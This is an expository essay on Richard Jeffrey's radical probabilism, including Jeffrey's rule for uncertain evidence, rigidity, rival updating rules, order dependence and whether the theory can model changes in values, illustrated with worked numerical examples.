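# Radical probabilism and whether it can model changes in values

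## Beliefs, values and the question of how they change

Radical probabilism is a view about rational belief that the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) developed over some four decades. On this view, a person can change her mind rationally without having learned anything for certain, and no fixed rule has to determine what she believes next. Jeffrey also wrote a theory of decision in which beliefs and desires have the same objects, which raises the question of whether his account of changing beliefs has a counterpart for desires and values. Philosophers have proposed several, and they disagree about how far any of them succeeds.

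### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability P between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Bets give the number a meaning. In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) used the example of the hypothesis that Mars once had life. Someone with a credence of 1/10 in it would pay at most one dollar for a ticket that returns ten dollars if the hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise. One dollar is the ticket's expectation, which is the average of its possible values, each weighted by the credence that it will be the actual one. Here that is 1/10 of ten dollars plus 9/10 of nothing.

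Prices also show why credences have to add up. Jeffrey imagined an election in which exactly three of the candidates are sages. One ticket pays a dollar if any sage wins. Three other tickets, one for each sage, pay a dollar if that sage wins. Whoever wins the election, the three tickets together pay the same as the single ticket. A person who prices the three together differently from the single ticket has put two prices on the same payoff, and a trader who notices can take money from her whatever the result. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

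A partition is a set of propositions exactly one of which is true. Suppose Ruth, a law student, is sure that she will either practise law at a certain firm or teach in a school, and that legal work at the firm is either mostly court work or mostly desk work. These possibilities form a partition with three cells, and her credences are 0.3 in court work (C), 0.3 in desk work (D) and 0.4 in teaching (T).

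Now a friend who joined the firm last year tells Ruth that he has hardly been in court. She trusts him completely, so she becomes certain of this fact, which we can call E. Conditionalization is the rule that when she learns E with certainty, her new credence in any proposition X should be her old P(X given E), which equals P(X and E) divided by P(E). Before he told her, Ruth thought E unlikely if the job is mostly court work (0.2) and likely if it is mostly desk work (0.8). If she teaches, the firm might still be of either kind, so she gave E a probability of 0.5 in that case.

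| Cell | Old credence | P(E given the cell) | P(the cell and E) | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court work (C) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Desk work (D) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Teaching (T) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The fourth column sums to 0.5, which is P(E), and dividing each of its entries by 0.5 gives the last column. Ruth's confidence that she will practise law is still 0.6, but she now expects to work at a desk.

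### Dogmatic and radical probabilism

Ruth's whole update follows from one proposition whose credence went to 1. Jeffrey called the view that every rational change of belief is like this "dogmatic probabilism". A dogmatic probabilist needs only a starting set of credences and a supply of certainties on which to condition. In *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (online 2022), a paper in Jeffrey's memory, Richard Bradley describes the opposing view as denying both that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world and that only the learning of certainties can justify a change of belief. Simon Huttegger opens his chapter *Radical Probabilism* (2017) with Jeffrey's phrase for this opposing view: "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots".

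Jeffrey began in the tradition he later opposed. According to his *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, he was a logical positivist as a teenager, which led him to study with Rudolf Carnap in Chicago and later to do a doctorate with Carl Hempel at Princeton. Carnap was looking for an inductive logic that included a correct initial probability function. Jeffrey's 1957 Princeton thesis, *Contributions to the Theory of Inductive Probability*, survives in his papers, as does his correspondence with Carnap. He then spent four years on *The Logic of Decision* (1965). According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he completed it during a year at the Institute for Advanced Study at Kurt Gödel's invitation. In its eleventh chapter he argued against conditionalization as the general rule for changing beliefs, and he did so again in papers of 1968, 1970 and 1975. The label "radical probabilism"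 belongs to the last part of his career, when he collected his essays as *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992).

Jeffrey put the case most compactly in his 1983 essay *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, where he asked what new evidence we are supposed to condition on. It cannot be just any proposition we have newly become certain of, because there may be many of these, and conditioning on different ones gives different results. Jeffrey argued that conditioning on all of them together does not solve the problem, because much of the time we cannot formulate any sentence we would be prepared to condition on, and because our new certainties, even taken together, leave out too much of what influenced us.

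His example, taken from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, is a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You are sure that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, but you have no strong view about which. Within moments of hearing the recording, your credence that it is Gielgud rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound justified this change, but you could not describe them in a sentence that you now fully believe. The sentence would be immensely long, and you would not recognise it if someone else wrote it out.

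Jeffrey denied that people are irrational if they can't say what it was about the voice, even though one may feel that some sentence must state such definite evidence. He granted that it would be good to be able to say, but pointed out that we recognise friends' faces and handwriting, and the smell of familiar food, in the same way. I find no good answer to this for those who think ordinary people ought to update only by conditionalization. The example has less force against someone who offers conditionalization as a description of an ideal reasoner, with a vocabulary rich enough to capture every nuance of a voice. They would still need to explain how that ideal is relevant to the person listening to the record.

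Jeffrey still held that conditionalization is the right way to update when the person now fully believes E and her credences conditional on E have not changed. Ruth's case meets both conditions. For cases like the recording, he offered a more general formula, now known as Jeffrey's rule, which lets the credences over a partition shift without any of them reaching 1. Jeffrey's rule has its own condition, and he thought the rule was unjustified when that condition fails. Bradley accordingly treats these methods as tools in an "art of judgment" and denies that they are valid rules of inference.

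Coherence, the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability, still binds everybody. Jeffrey (1999) compared those laws to logic, which helps us spot inconsistencies, but "mere logic does not tell us how to make up our minds". If credences are subjective and coherence is the only test, it is hard to see how one coherent opinion could be better than another, or why anyone should take advice from a decision theory built on such opinions. Lyle Zynda, in *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (online 2022), treats these as the main challenges to Jeffrey and argues that both can be met. Jeffrey's own answer was that we do grade coherent opinions as more or less reasonable, by standards that we draw from experience of how our methods have worked. That answer is respectable for opinions about voices and weather, where experience eventually shows who was right.

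### Desirability

Credences alone do not lead anyone to act, so decision theory adds a measure of how much a person wants things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the usual way to measure this with a person who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and look for the lottery between those two that the person likes exactly as much as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's value is the lottery's expected value, 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful.

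In the best-known version of the theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, beliefs are about states of the world, such as whether it will rain, and desires are about outcomes, such as a miserable wet stroll. An act links each state to an outcome. Its expected utility is the sum, over the states, of the person's credence in the state times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. When a person learns something, her credences change and so do the expected utilities of her acts, but her utility function over outcomes does not.

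Savage's outcomes have to be specific enough for this to be plausible. If you enjoy lemonade more on hot days than on cold ones, the outcome must be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade", because the appeal of lemonade depends on the state. With outcomes this specific, wanting lemonade more when the forecast turns warmer is a change in your credence about which outcome you would get, not a change in your basic desires.

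Jeffrey's theory has no such division of labour. Propositions are the objects of both belief and desire, so that one can ask of "it will rain" both how likely it is and how welcome it would be. The desirability V of a proposition measures how good the news would be that it is true. For any two incompatible propositions X and Y in which the person has some credence,

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

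The formula is a weighted average. The weight on V(X) is P(X) divided by P(X) + P(Y), which is the credence that X is true given that X or Y is true. So a disjunction can never be better than both of its parts or worse than both.

Suppose that Ruth gives court work a desirability of 10, desk work 0 and teaching 4, and that her friend's report does not in itself make any of these three lives better or worse. Practising law is the proposition "C or D". Before the report, its desirability is (0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.6 = 5, which is higher than that of teaching. After the report, it is (0.12 × 10 + 0.48 × 0) / 0.6 = 2, which is lower. Her preference between the careers has reversed, although the desirabilities of the cells have not changed.

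Ruth's own choice of career gets a credence here like any other event, almost as if she were a spectator of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the uncomfortable part of the set-up. It matters more for the present subject that Jeffrey's cells need not be ultimate outcomes. The 10 that Ruth gives to court work is an average over better and worse ways for court work to go, which can be divided again. In Savage's theory, the utilities of ultimate outcomes stay fixed while the values of everything that depends on them change. Jeffrey's formula works the same way at every level of detail and does not single out any level as the one where a person's real values lie. It also relates Ruth's desirabilities to one another only at a single time, so it does not determine how they may differ from one year to the next.

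### Three ways to go off a career

Ruth withdraws her application to the firm, trains as a teacher, and tells her parents that her values have changed. She could mean at least three things.

She may have changed only her beliefs about means, as in the numbers above. She wants a life in court as much as before but has concluded that this firm would not give her one. If her friend had reported a hearing every morning, she would still be going there.

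Or Ruth may have found out what she valued all along. Suppose that the friend never wrote, and that Ruth spent a summer at the firm and got all the court work she had hoped for, but it bored her. Thinking back to the school debates that had turned her towards law, she realised that she had never cared much about winning them. She had enjoyed explaining a hard point until somebody understood it. On this reading, there was already a fact about what Ruth valued before the summer began, and she was wrong to think that the courtroom was worth 10 to her. A theorist can try to represent that opinion as a credence in a value hypothesis, a candidate answer to the question of what she values.

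Another possibility is that what she values for its own sake has changed. At twenty she loved to win, and she was right to think she did. By thirty she no longer does, though she has had no news about the firm and has not discovered that she was wrong about herself. In the model, V(C) drops from 10 to 3 while her credences stay at their original values, so the value of practising law is (0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.6 = 1.5, well below that of teaching.

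Ruth withdraws her application in all three stories. One way to tell them apart is to ask what she should now say about her younger self, who wanted the job. If her beliefs about means have changed, her younger self was misinformed about the firm. If she has found out what she valued all along, her younger self was misinformed about herself. If her basic values have changed, her younger self was not misinformed about anything. I suspect people often cannot answer with much confidence, since it is easy to mistake a new value for an old one that had gone unnoticed.

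The formal theory does not remove the difficulty. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences meeting certain conditions always fit some pair of credences and desirabilities under Jeffrey's formula, but the pair need not be unique. The same ranking of propositions can even fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more probable. Jeffrey accepted this and treated a state of belief as a set of probability functions. Others have restored uniqueness by adding requirements. James Joyce added conditions on comparative belief, and Bradley included conditional propositions in the ranking. Without such an addition, a record of how Ruth's preferences shifted may not be enough to determine how much of the shift was in her beliefs and how much in her desires.

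One can also try to turn the third story into the first by dividing court work into the kind that would matter to Ruth and the kind that would not. The fall from 10 to 3 then becomes a fall in her credence that the work would matter to her, and the desirabilities of the finer cells need not change. But this credence is about what Ruth cares for, or will come to care for, rather than about the firm, so the change in her values is now the subject of one of her beliefs. Whether that is progress depends on whether there was a fact about her values for the belief to get right.

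Standard decision theory has a rule for changing beliefs but holds basic values fixed. It easily handles a change of belief about means, and it may be able to handle self-discovery if one can legitimately assign credences to value hypotheses. A change in basic values falls outside the theory, which treats it as something that happens to a person and that she cannot do well or badly. Dogmatic probabilism similarly takes a starting point as given and then allows rational change only through learning facts. Jeffrey rejected both of these commitments for belief. He also published "A Note on the Kinematics of Preference" in 1977, and Bradley has since applied Jeffrey's models of belief change to changes in preference.

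The recording example suggests why a looser theory of belief change would have trouble covering values too. You were right to move to 0.9 without being able to say why, partly because a particular person was reading and your ear is a fair guide to who it was. If Ruth moves from 10 to 3 without being able to say why, it is much less clear what would make her new number right.

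## Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

Someone who hears the Shakespeare recording and becomes 90 per cent sure that the reader is Gielgud has no sentence to conditionalize on, but she does have new credences for the two possible readers. Jeffrey's rule uses new credences like these to determine what all her other credences should be. Jeffrey introduced the rule in his 1957 thesis and called the method probability kinematics. Diaconis and Zabell's *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982) credits the Oxford astronomer W. F. Donkin with partly anticipating it in 1851.

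### The cloth by candlelight

In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey described a man who inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green to him, but he concedes that it might be blue or, very improbably, violet. His credences in green, blue and violet were .30, .30 and .40 before he looked, and .70, .25 and .05 afterwards.

The man is certain that the cloth is one of these three colours, but he was already certain of that before he looked, so conditionalizing on it would change nothing. As with the recording, Jeffrey doubted that any available proposition captured how the cloth looked to the man, so he described only the effect on the man, by giving his new credences in the three colours.

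Suppose the man keeps a shop and wants to know whether he will sell the cloth tomorrow. He gives a sale a probability of .4 if the cloth is green, .4 if it is blue and .8 if it is violet. Before he lit the candle, his credence in a sale was

(.30 × .4) + (.30 × .4) + (.40 × .8) = .56.

By candlelight he learned something about the colour of the cloth but nothing about how well each colour sells. So he keeps the three conditional credences and changes only their weights:

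(.70 × .4) + (.25 × .4) + (.05 × .8) = .42.

He is less hopeful now because violet, the colour that sells best, has almost dropped out.

### Deriving the rule

For any proposition X and any partition, Jeffrey's rule is

new P(X) = the sum, over the cells, of old P(X given the cell) × new P(the cell).

A very similar formula holds for everyone whose credences are coherent, however they changed their minds, because it is one of the laws of probability:

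new P(X) = the sum, over the cells, of new P(X given the cell) × new P(the cell).

The shopkeeper cannot use this law alone to work out his new credence in a sale, because he would first need to know his new conditional credences. Rigidity is the condition that credences conditional on each cell stay the same through an update, so that new P(X given the cell) equals old P(X given the cell) for every X. When this condition holds, we can substitute the old conditional credences for the new ones, which turns the law into Jeffrey's rule. Anyone who is coherent and meets the rigidity condition will therefore end up with the credences that the rule gives.

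Conditionalization is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which the probability of one cell goes to 1. If the shopkeeper had carried the cloth into daylight and become certain that it was green, the terms for blue and violet would have dropped to zero, and his credence in a sale would have been his old P(sale given green), or .4. In the chapter *Probability*, Jeffrey proved that conditionalizing is equivalent to meeting two conditions together, certainty in the evidence and unchanged credences conditional on it. His rule drops the certainty condition and requires rigidity, meaning unchanged conditional credences, for every cell.

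Rigidity means that the odds between any two possibilities within a cell do not change, so the credence in each possibility in the cell is multiplied by the same factor. The shopkeeper's credence in green rose from .30 to .70, a factor of 7/3, so the credence in each of the two possibilities in which the cloth is green also rose by that factor.

| Possibility | Old credence | Factor | New credence |
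|---|---|---|---|
| Green, sold | .12 | 7/3 | .28 |
| Green, unsold | .18 | 7/3 | .42 |
| Blue, sold | .12 | 5/6 | .10 |
| Blue, unsold | .18 | 5/6 | .15 |
| Violet, sold | .32 | 1/8 | .04 |
| Violet, unsold | .08 | 1/8 | .01 |

An update of this kind can change a decision. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2010), in *Belief revision generalized*, imagine an employer, Ann, whose credence that a candidate, Bob, is competent is 1/2. She thinks that a competent candidate has a 4/5 chance of having work experience and an incompetent one a 1/5 chance. She writes to ask Bob about his experience and plans to hire him if he has some, because her credence in his competence would then be 4/5. But his reply is in such poor English that her credence in his competence falls to 1/8 before she has taken in what he says. Ann had never considered that the letter might be badly written, so she had no old credence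 conditional on that. By Jeffrey's rule, she keeps her old credences about his experience conditional on his being competent or not. When she reads on and learns that he does have experience, she conditionalizes, which raises her credence in his competence to only 4/11, and she turns him down.

### The smallest change that fits

One can also describe Jeffrey's rule without mentioning rigidity. Of all the credence functions that give the cells their new values, the rule selects the one closest to the old credences. Diaconis and Zabell proved this for several measures of closeness, including the best known, relative entropy. Calculating it means dividing the new credence in each possibility by the old one, taking the logarithm of each result, and averaging these logarithms with the new credences as weights. The average is zero if no credence has changed and positive otherwise. For the update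 in the table, it is about 0.44, using natural logarithms.

Suppose the shopkeeper accepts the new colour credences but is reluctant to think a sale less likely. To keep his credence in a sale at .56, he has to change something else. He could raise his credence in a sale given green from .4 to .6, since (.70 × .6) + (.25 × .4) + (.05 × .8) = .56. The relative entropy is then about 0.50, which is a bigger overall change than if he had let his credence in a sale fall.

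The proof splits relative entropy into two parts. One comes from the change in the credences of the cells, and the new colour credences fix it at 0.44. The other comes from changes in the credences conditional on each cell. This part is never negative, and it is zero only if those conditional credences stay the same, so the total is smallest when rigidity holds.

The variation distance is the largest gap between the old and new credence in any proposition. It does not separate the shopkeeper's two options, because both score .40, the rise in the credence that the cloth is green. Jeffrey's rule minimizes this distance as well, but other updates can tie with it.

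Several writers, including P. M. Williams in a 1980 paper, had used minimal change to justify the rule. Diaconis and Zabell called this approach "mechanical updating", because it does not involve checking whether the person's conditional credences have stayed the same. They were cautious about extending it to cases where someone adopts new credences on two partitions at once, because minimizing relative entropy and minimizing variation distance can then give different results. They therefore distrusted any claim that minimizing relative entropy is the only correct way to revise credences.

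Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, give a shorter proof of a theorem by Bart Jacobs about internal states that produce predictions. According to the theorem, updating such a state by Jeffrey's rule reduces the relative entropy (another name for Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the observations and the predictions. Relative entropy here measures how well the predictions fit the data, whereas Diaconis and Zabell use it to measure how close the new credences stay to the old ones.

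Dietrich and colleagues derive the rule from two axioms, with no measure of distance. The new credences must fit what the person has learned, and any credence on which this input is "silent" must stay the same. "Silent" has to mean more than "compatible with any value of that credence". The shopkeeper's new colour credences are compatible with any credence in a sale, which was .56, and with any credence in a sale given green, given blue or given violet, but he cannot keep all four of his old values.

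Dietrich and colleagues therefore count an input as silent about a credence only if that credence could take any value while the rest of the person's belief state stays fixed. By this definition, the input is silent about the shopkeeper's credence in a sale given green. It is not silent about his overall credence in a sale, because once we fix his credences in the colours given a sale and given no sale, his new credence in green constrains it. Using this definition, they prove that Jeffrey's rule is the only rule that satisfies both axioms for inputs of this kind, and that conditionalization is the only one when the input is a certainty.

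### When rigidity fails

None of these results shows that rigidity holds in a particular case. In *Probability*, Jeffrey gives a counterexample involving jelly beans. You draw a bean from a bag in which the blue beans taste of grape, while half of the green ones taste of lime and half of mint. You see that the bean is green. If you conditionalize on "green", your credence in mint will be 1/2. But you also see the shade of green, and you know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade, so your credence in mint should be 2/3. Looking at the bean made you certain of its colour but also changed what that colour indicates about its flavour. If a reliable source had instead sent you a telegram saying only "green", you would have learned nothing about the shade, and 1/2 would have been right.

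The same thing can happen by candlelight if the shopkeeper notices that the cloth, if green, is the dark bottle green that his customers like best. His credence in a sale given green rises from .4 to .6, and his overall credence in a sale stays at .56. When we measured this update by relative entropy, it seemed to change his credences more than necessary, but here it is the right one. If he applied Jeffrey's rule to the three colours, he would ignore part of what he saw. Minimal change is a good guide only when the experience taught him nothing beyond the new credences in the cells.

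The shopkeeper could save the rule by using a finer partition, with bottle green and pale green as separate cells. He would then need an old credence in a sale for each shade. That is easy with two shades, but candlelight might reveal any number of them. Having a prior opinion about them all is close to what Jeffrey thought people could not do when he argued against conditionalization.

### Bradley's rule for conditional belief

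Sometimes a conditional credence changes first. Suppose that, before lighting the candle, the shopkeeper overhears some customers and gets the impression that green is coming into fashion. His credence in a sale given green goes from .4 to .6, but he has learned nothing about the colour of his own cloth. In *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2005), Bradley argued that changes like this can be basic, meaning that we cannot always analyse them as the result of conditionalizing on some fact. He proposed a rule for them, which Dietrich and colleagues call Adams's rule after Ernst Adams, whose work on the logic of conditionals inspired it.

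The rule does not change the credence in the condition. The shopkeeper's credence in green stays at .30, but his credence in "green and sold" rises from .12 to .18, and his credence in "green and unsold" falls from .18 to .12. His credences conditional on either of these, or on the cloth not being green, stay the same. His credence in a sale becomes .18 + .12 + .32 = .62. Jeffrey's rule would give the same answer with "green and sold", "green and unsold" and "not green" as the cells, but he would first have to work out the new credences in those cells.

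If the shopkeeper used relative entropy to find the smallest change that makes his credence in a sale given green .6, he would also lower his credence that the cloth is green, from .30 to about .28. It is hard to see why hearing that green is popular should make him less confident that this cloth is green. Dietrich and colleagues report that Douven and Romeijn recovered Bradley's rule by swapping the old and new credences in the formula for relative entropy. Someone who already accepts the rule can choose a measure that agrees with it, but that choice gives a doubter little reason to accept the rule.

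Bradley's rule can fail too. If green cloth is now popular, and this piece has been on the shelf for a month, the shopkeeper has reason to lower the credence that it is green, which the rule holds fixed. Bradley made the general point that a change in a conditional belief can give inferential grounds for changing an unconditional belief, and vice versa.

### Yablo's active conditioning

In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) thinks that rigidity fails very often and proposes a rule for those cases. In a simplified version of his main example, Al and Betty each toss a coin on a stage, and you learn that at least one of the coins landed heads. You gave each of the four possible outcomes a credence of 1/4, so conditionalization raises your credence in two heads from 1/4 to 1/3. Yablo agrees with this increase if someone behind a curtain holds up a sign saying that the coins did not both land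 tails.

Suppose instead that you see the coin on the left land heads, while a curtain hides the other, and you cannot tell whose coin you saw. The hidden coin is as likely to be heads as tails, so your credence in two heads should be 1/2. On Yablo's account, you have learned the same proposition in both cases, namely that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. Your credence in two heads should depend on how you learned that proposition.

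Yablo's rule, which he calls active conditioning, uses truthmakers, the facts that make a proposition true. "Al's coin or Betty's landed heads" has two, Al's heads and Betty's heads. The cells of the partition are hypotheses about which of these facts, or which combination, you observed. You assign new credences to these hypotheses, then use them as weights to average your old credences conditional on each hypothesis. In the second case, you are 1/2 confident that you saw Al's coin and 1/2 confident that you saw Betty's. Either way, the other coin has a 1/2 chance of heads, so your new credence that both landed heads is 1/2. Active conditioning has the form of Jeffrey's rule, applied to hypotheses about what you observed. It is non-rigid only relative to the proposition you learned.

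A defender of conditionalization can reply that you also learned that the left-hand coin landed heads. Conditionalizing on that gives 1/2 without any new rule, so the reply succeeds in this case. Yablo sees nothing definitively wrong with adding the circumstances of learning to what a person learned, but he argues that a full description of them would soon be too complex for anyone to have credences conditional on it.

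His argument is stronger in a case with two coins, where you get two glimpses of a coin showing heads, a moment apart, and cannot tell whether it was the same coin. If the look of the coins leaves you 1/2 confident that you saw both, your credence that both are heads should be 3/4. It would be hard to say which features of the glimpses justify the 1/2.

Active conditioning also has a consequence that many will resist. In an example that Yablo takes from Stephan Krämer, a doctor tells you that your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken. This is true in exactly the same circumstances as "your ankle is sprained". If your credence in a break was 1/2, and you thought breaks and sprains were independent, conditionalizing on what the doctor said leaves that credence at 1/2. Yablo thinks it should rise, to 3/4 if you are undecided between the doctor's having found only a sprain and her having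 found both.

You can accept the 3/4 and still deny that two equivalent propositions are different evidence, because you also learned that the doctor chose those words, and you could conditionalize on that. Yablo grants that some will find this attractive, but he considers it a step back to when philosophers updated on appearances.

### A partition for every change

Active conditioning and Jeffrey's treatment of the cloth use different partitions, and the choice matters a great deal. Any change in credences over a list of basic possibilities is a Jeffrey update on some partition, provided that no possibility rises from zero. To construct this partition, one divides the new credence in each possibility by the old one and puts possibilities with the same ratio into the same cell. All credences within a cell have then changed by the same factor, so the odds there are the same as before and rigidity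 holds. Diaconis and Zabell show that no coarser partition would work. If all the ratios differ, each possibility has its own cell, and the rule returns the new credences that one put in.

The shopkeeper who recognised the bottle green violated rigidity on the three colours, but he followed Jeffrey's rule exactly on a partition into "green and sold", "green and unsold", "blue" and "violet". The ratios of new to old probability are 7/2 for "green and sold", 14/9 for "green and unsold", 5/6 for both blue possibilities and 1/8 for both violet ones, so the ratio is constant within each of the four cells.

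Or suppose he ignores the cloth and raises his credence in a sale from .56 to .95 because he badly needs the money. If he keeps the odds within "sold" and within "unsold" the same, this is a valid Jeffrey update on those two cells. So the rule on its own forbids nothing except raising a credence from zero.

This does not favour conditionalization, because Diaconis and Zabell also show that conditionalization can represent any such change over finitely many possibilities, provided we may add a suitable proposition to the old credences after the fact. Under either rule, the wishful shopkeeper's mistake is that he had no reason for the change.

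A person has good reason to apply Jeffrey's rule only if she judges that her experience bears on the cells and not on anything within them. Diaconis and Zabell wrote of checking this condition, "Mathematics has nothing to offer here." They gave an example in which someone can sensibly make the judgment. She is thinking about three future trials of a new surgical procedure, and she regards different orders of the same successes and failures as equally likely. A colleague tells her that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. She has no prior credence conditional on such a report, but she judges that it has no bearing on the order of successes and failures in the three trials.

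So she uses the number of successes as her partition. If her credence in exactly two successes becomes .36, she gives .12 to each of the three orders in which they could occur. If her colleague had added that almost all the failures were among the first operations, she would have had reason to think the order mattered and would have needed a different partition.

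## Where uncertain updates come from and whether their order matters

The shopkeeper can't use Jeffrey's rule to judge whether .70 was a reasonable credence in green after what he saw by candlelight. If he has two such experiences, his final credences may also depend on which comes first.

### Two pieces of cloth

Suppose two pieces of cloth lie side by side, and the shopkeeper thinks they probably came from the same bolt. Let A be the proposition that the left piece is green and B the proposition that the right piece is green. His credence is .4 that both are green, .1 that only the left one is, .1 that only the right one is, and .4 that neither is. His credence in A is therefore .5, as is his credence in B.

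He looks at the right piece by candlelight and raises his credence in B to .6. By Jeffrey's rule, he multiplies his credences in the two possibilities where B is true by 1.2 and the other two by .8. This raises his credence in A to .56, because the pieces probably match. Then he looks at the left piece and sets his credence in A to .6.

| Possibility | At the start | After setting P(B) to .6 | After then setting P(A) to .6 |
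|---|---|---|---|
| Both green | .400 | .480 | .514 |
| Only the left green | .100 | .080 | .086 |
| Only the right green | .100 | .120 | .109 |
| Neither green | .400 | .320 | .291 |

He ends with a credence of .6 in A and about .623 in B. If he had looked at the left piece first, he would have ended with .623 in A and .6 in B. So he ends up more confident about whichever piece he looks at first, although he had no reason to favour either.

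The order dependence of Jeffrey's rule seems wrong. Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?*, gives the example of a detective who finds the murder weapon in the maid's room and hears testimony about her alibi. The detective should reach the same opinion of her guilt whichever comes first. Several philosophers considered the order dependence a defect, and Jeffrey himself came to prefer a different way of handling such cases.

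The trouble comes from treating the two looks as equally informative because both ended at .6. The first look multiplied the odds on B by 1.5, from 1:1 to 3:2. The second multiplied the odds on A by only about 1.18, from 14:11 to 3:2. In the reverse order, the look at the left piece would have had the larger effect. So when the shopkeeper reverses the order of the numbers he writes down, he also changes how much he learns from each look.

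Marc Lange made this point in 2000, and Weisberg illustrates it with a jelly bean seen in dim light. A first glance raises your credence that the bean is red from .1 to .8, and a second raises it to .9. If you reverse the two new credences, you go from .1 to .9 and then down to .8. But these can't be the same two glances in reverse order, because the later one now counts against red. The original glances multiplied the odds on red by 36 and then by 2.25. Applying those factors in reverse order would take you from .1 to .2 and then to .9, the same final credence as before.

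### Recording the strength of the evidence

In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed assigning each experience a number that measures how strongly it supports a proposition. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) gives a simplified version in which a person multiplies their old odds on the proposition by this number, β, to get their new odds, and then uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust their other credences. β does not depend on the person's old credence in the proposition, although their new credence does.

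Suppose each of the shopkeeper's looks favours green by 3:2. He multiplies his credence that both pieces are green by 3 × 3, his credence in each of the mixed possibilities by 3 × 2, and his credence that neither is green by 2 × 2. After he rescales the results to sum to 1, they are about .563, .094, .094 and .250. His credence that A is green and his credence that B is green both end at about .656, whichever piece he looks at first, because the factors can be multiplied in any order. Both credences end above .6 because a look at one piece is also evidence about the other.

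The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended the same arithmetic in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), under the name "virtual evidence". The reasoner supposes there is some evidence e, without a proposition stating what it is, and judges only how probable e would be given each cell of the partition. Only the ratios between these probabilities matter, so .6 and .4 have the same effect as .03 and .02.

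Virtual evidence is convenient when other people have gathered the evidence, because the person updating need not understand how they tested it. Suppose the shopkeeper returns to his original piece of cloth, with odds of 3:7 on green, and consults two friends. A dyer tests a thread and says the result is four times as likely if the cloth is green as if it is not. A tailor examines the weave and says it is twice as likely if the cloth is some other colour. If the shopkeeper thinks their errors are independent given the colour, he multiplies 3:7 by 4:1 and by 1:2 to get 6:7, or a credence of about .46.

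If a dyer says only that she is 80 per cent sure a cloth is green, her listener cannot tell how much of that confidence came from testing the cloth and how much from her prior opinion. Jeffrey therefore came to recommend that people report the factor by which an observation changed their odds. Someone with different prior odds can then multiply them by that factor.

Pearl and Jeffrey largely agreed, although Pearl's discussion reads as a criticism of Jeffrey. Jeffrey never thought that rationality requires everyone to follow his rule, and both men wanted to describe an uncertain update without a proposition that states the evidence. For a single update, their methods are interchangeable. Moving a credence from .5 to .6, for example, is the same as multiplying its odds by 1.5. Pearl and Jeffrey differ over what to keep fixed when the same evidence reaches someone with different credences.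 Pearl argued that people find it easier to judge whether two pieces of evidence are independent than whether rigidity holds.

Carl Wagner proved in 2002 that this is almost the only way to secure order independence. If two Jeffrey updates lead to the same credences in either order, each must multiply the odds by the same factor in both orders. Exceptions include cases where both updates concern the same proposition.

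Pettigrew and Weisberg apply this theorem to disagreement. If you are 40 per cent confident that a candidate will win an election and an equally well-informed columnist is 80 per cent confident, you might split the difference at 60 per cent and adjust your other credences by Jeffrey's rule. But if you do this with several columnists writing about different candidates, your final credences can depend on the order in which you read them. Multiplying the odds, 2:3 by 4:1, gives about 73 per cent and avoids the problem. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that this is the only method that avoids it in general and meets four further conditions. These include treating your opinion and the columnist's symmetrically, and giving 50 per cent when both opinions are 50 per cent.

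However, multiplying is not always wise. If you and the columnist are both at 80 per cent because you read the same poll, multiplying takes you to 94 per cent, although neither of you has told the other anything new.

### Looking twice

Daniel Garber raised a similar objection to Field in 1980. When the shopkeeper saw the cloth by candlelight, his credence in green rose from .30 to .70, which multiplies the odds by about 5.4. Suppose he looks away and then back, in the same light and from the same place, and the cloth looks exactly the same. If the same experience always multiplies the odds by the same factor, his credence rises to about .93, and a third look takes it to about .99. He could become practically certain by looking at the cloth repeatedly, although he has learned nothing since the first look.

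One reply is to attach the factor to what a person learns from an experience, given what she has already taken in. The shopkeeper learned nothing from the second look, so its factor is 1. Wagner takes these ratios to represent what someone learns, and he does not assume that she must learn the same thing from two identical sensations. The order of the two looks then does not matter, since whichever comes first has the factor of 5.4. This case is also one of the exceptions to his theorem, because both looks concern the same proposition.

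Pearl's version leads to the same conclusion, since the shopkeeper can multiply the ratios only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the colour. The figure of .93 may be about right if the candle flickers so much that the errors in the two looks are independent, but it is far too high if the same dim yellow light affects both looks.

These replies answer Garber's objection, but they give up part of what Field wanted, a number that depends only on the experience. If the factor can depend on whether the shopkeeper has already looked, we can ask whether it should also depend on what he believes about the candle.

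### A red bean under red light

Weisberg argues that we cannot have both order independence and a proper role for background beliefs. If you walk into a room and see what looks like a red jelly bean, your credence that it is red might rise from .1 to .9. If you then notice that the light fittings have a red tint, your credence should fall back to .1. If you had noticed the fittings first, the look of the bean should not have changed your credence at all. Your final credence should therefore depend on what you believe about the light, but not on the order in which you noticed the bean and the fittings.

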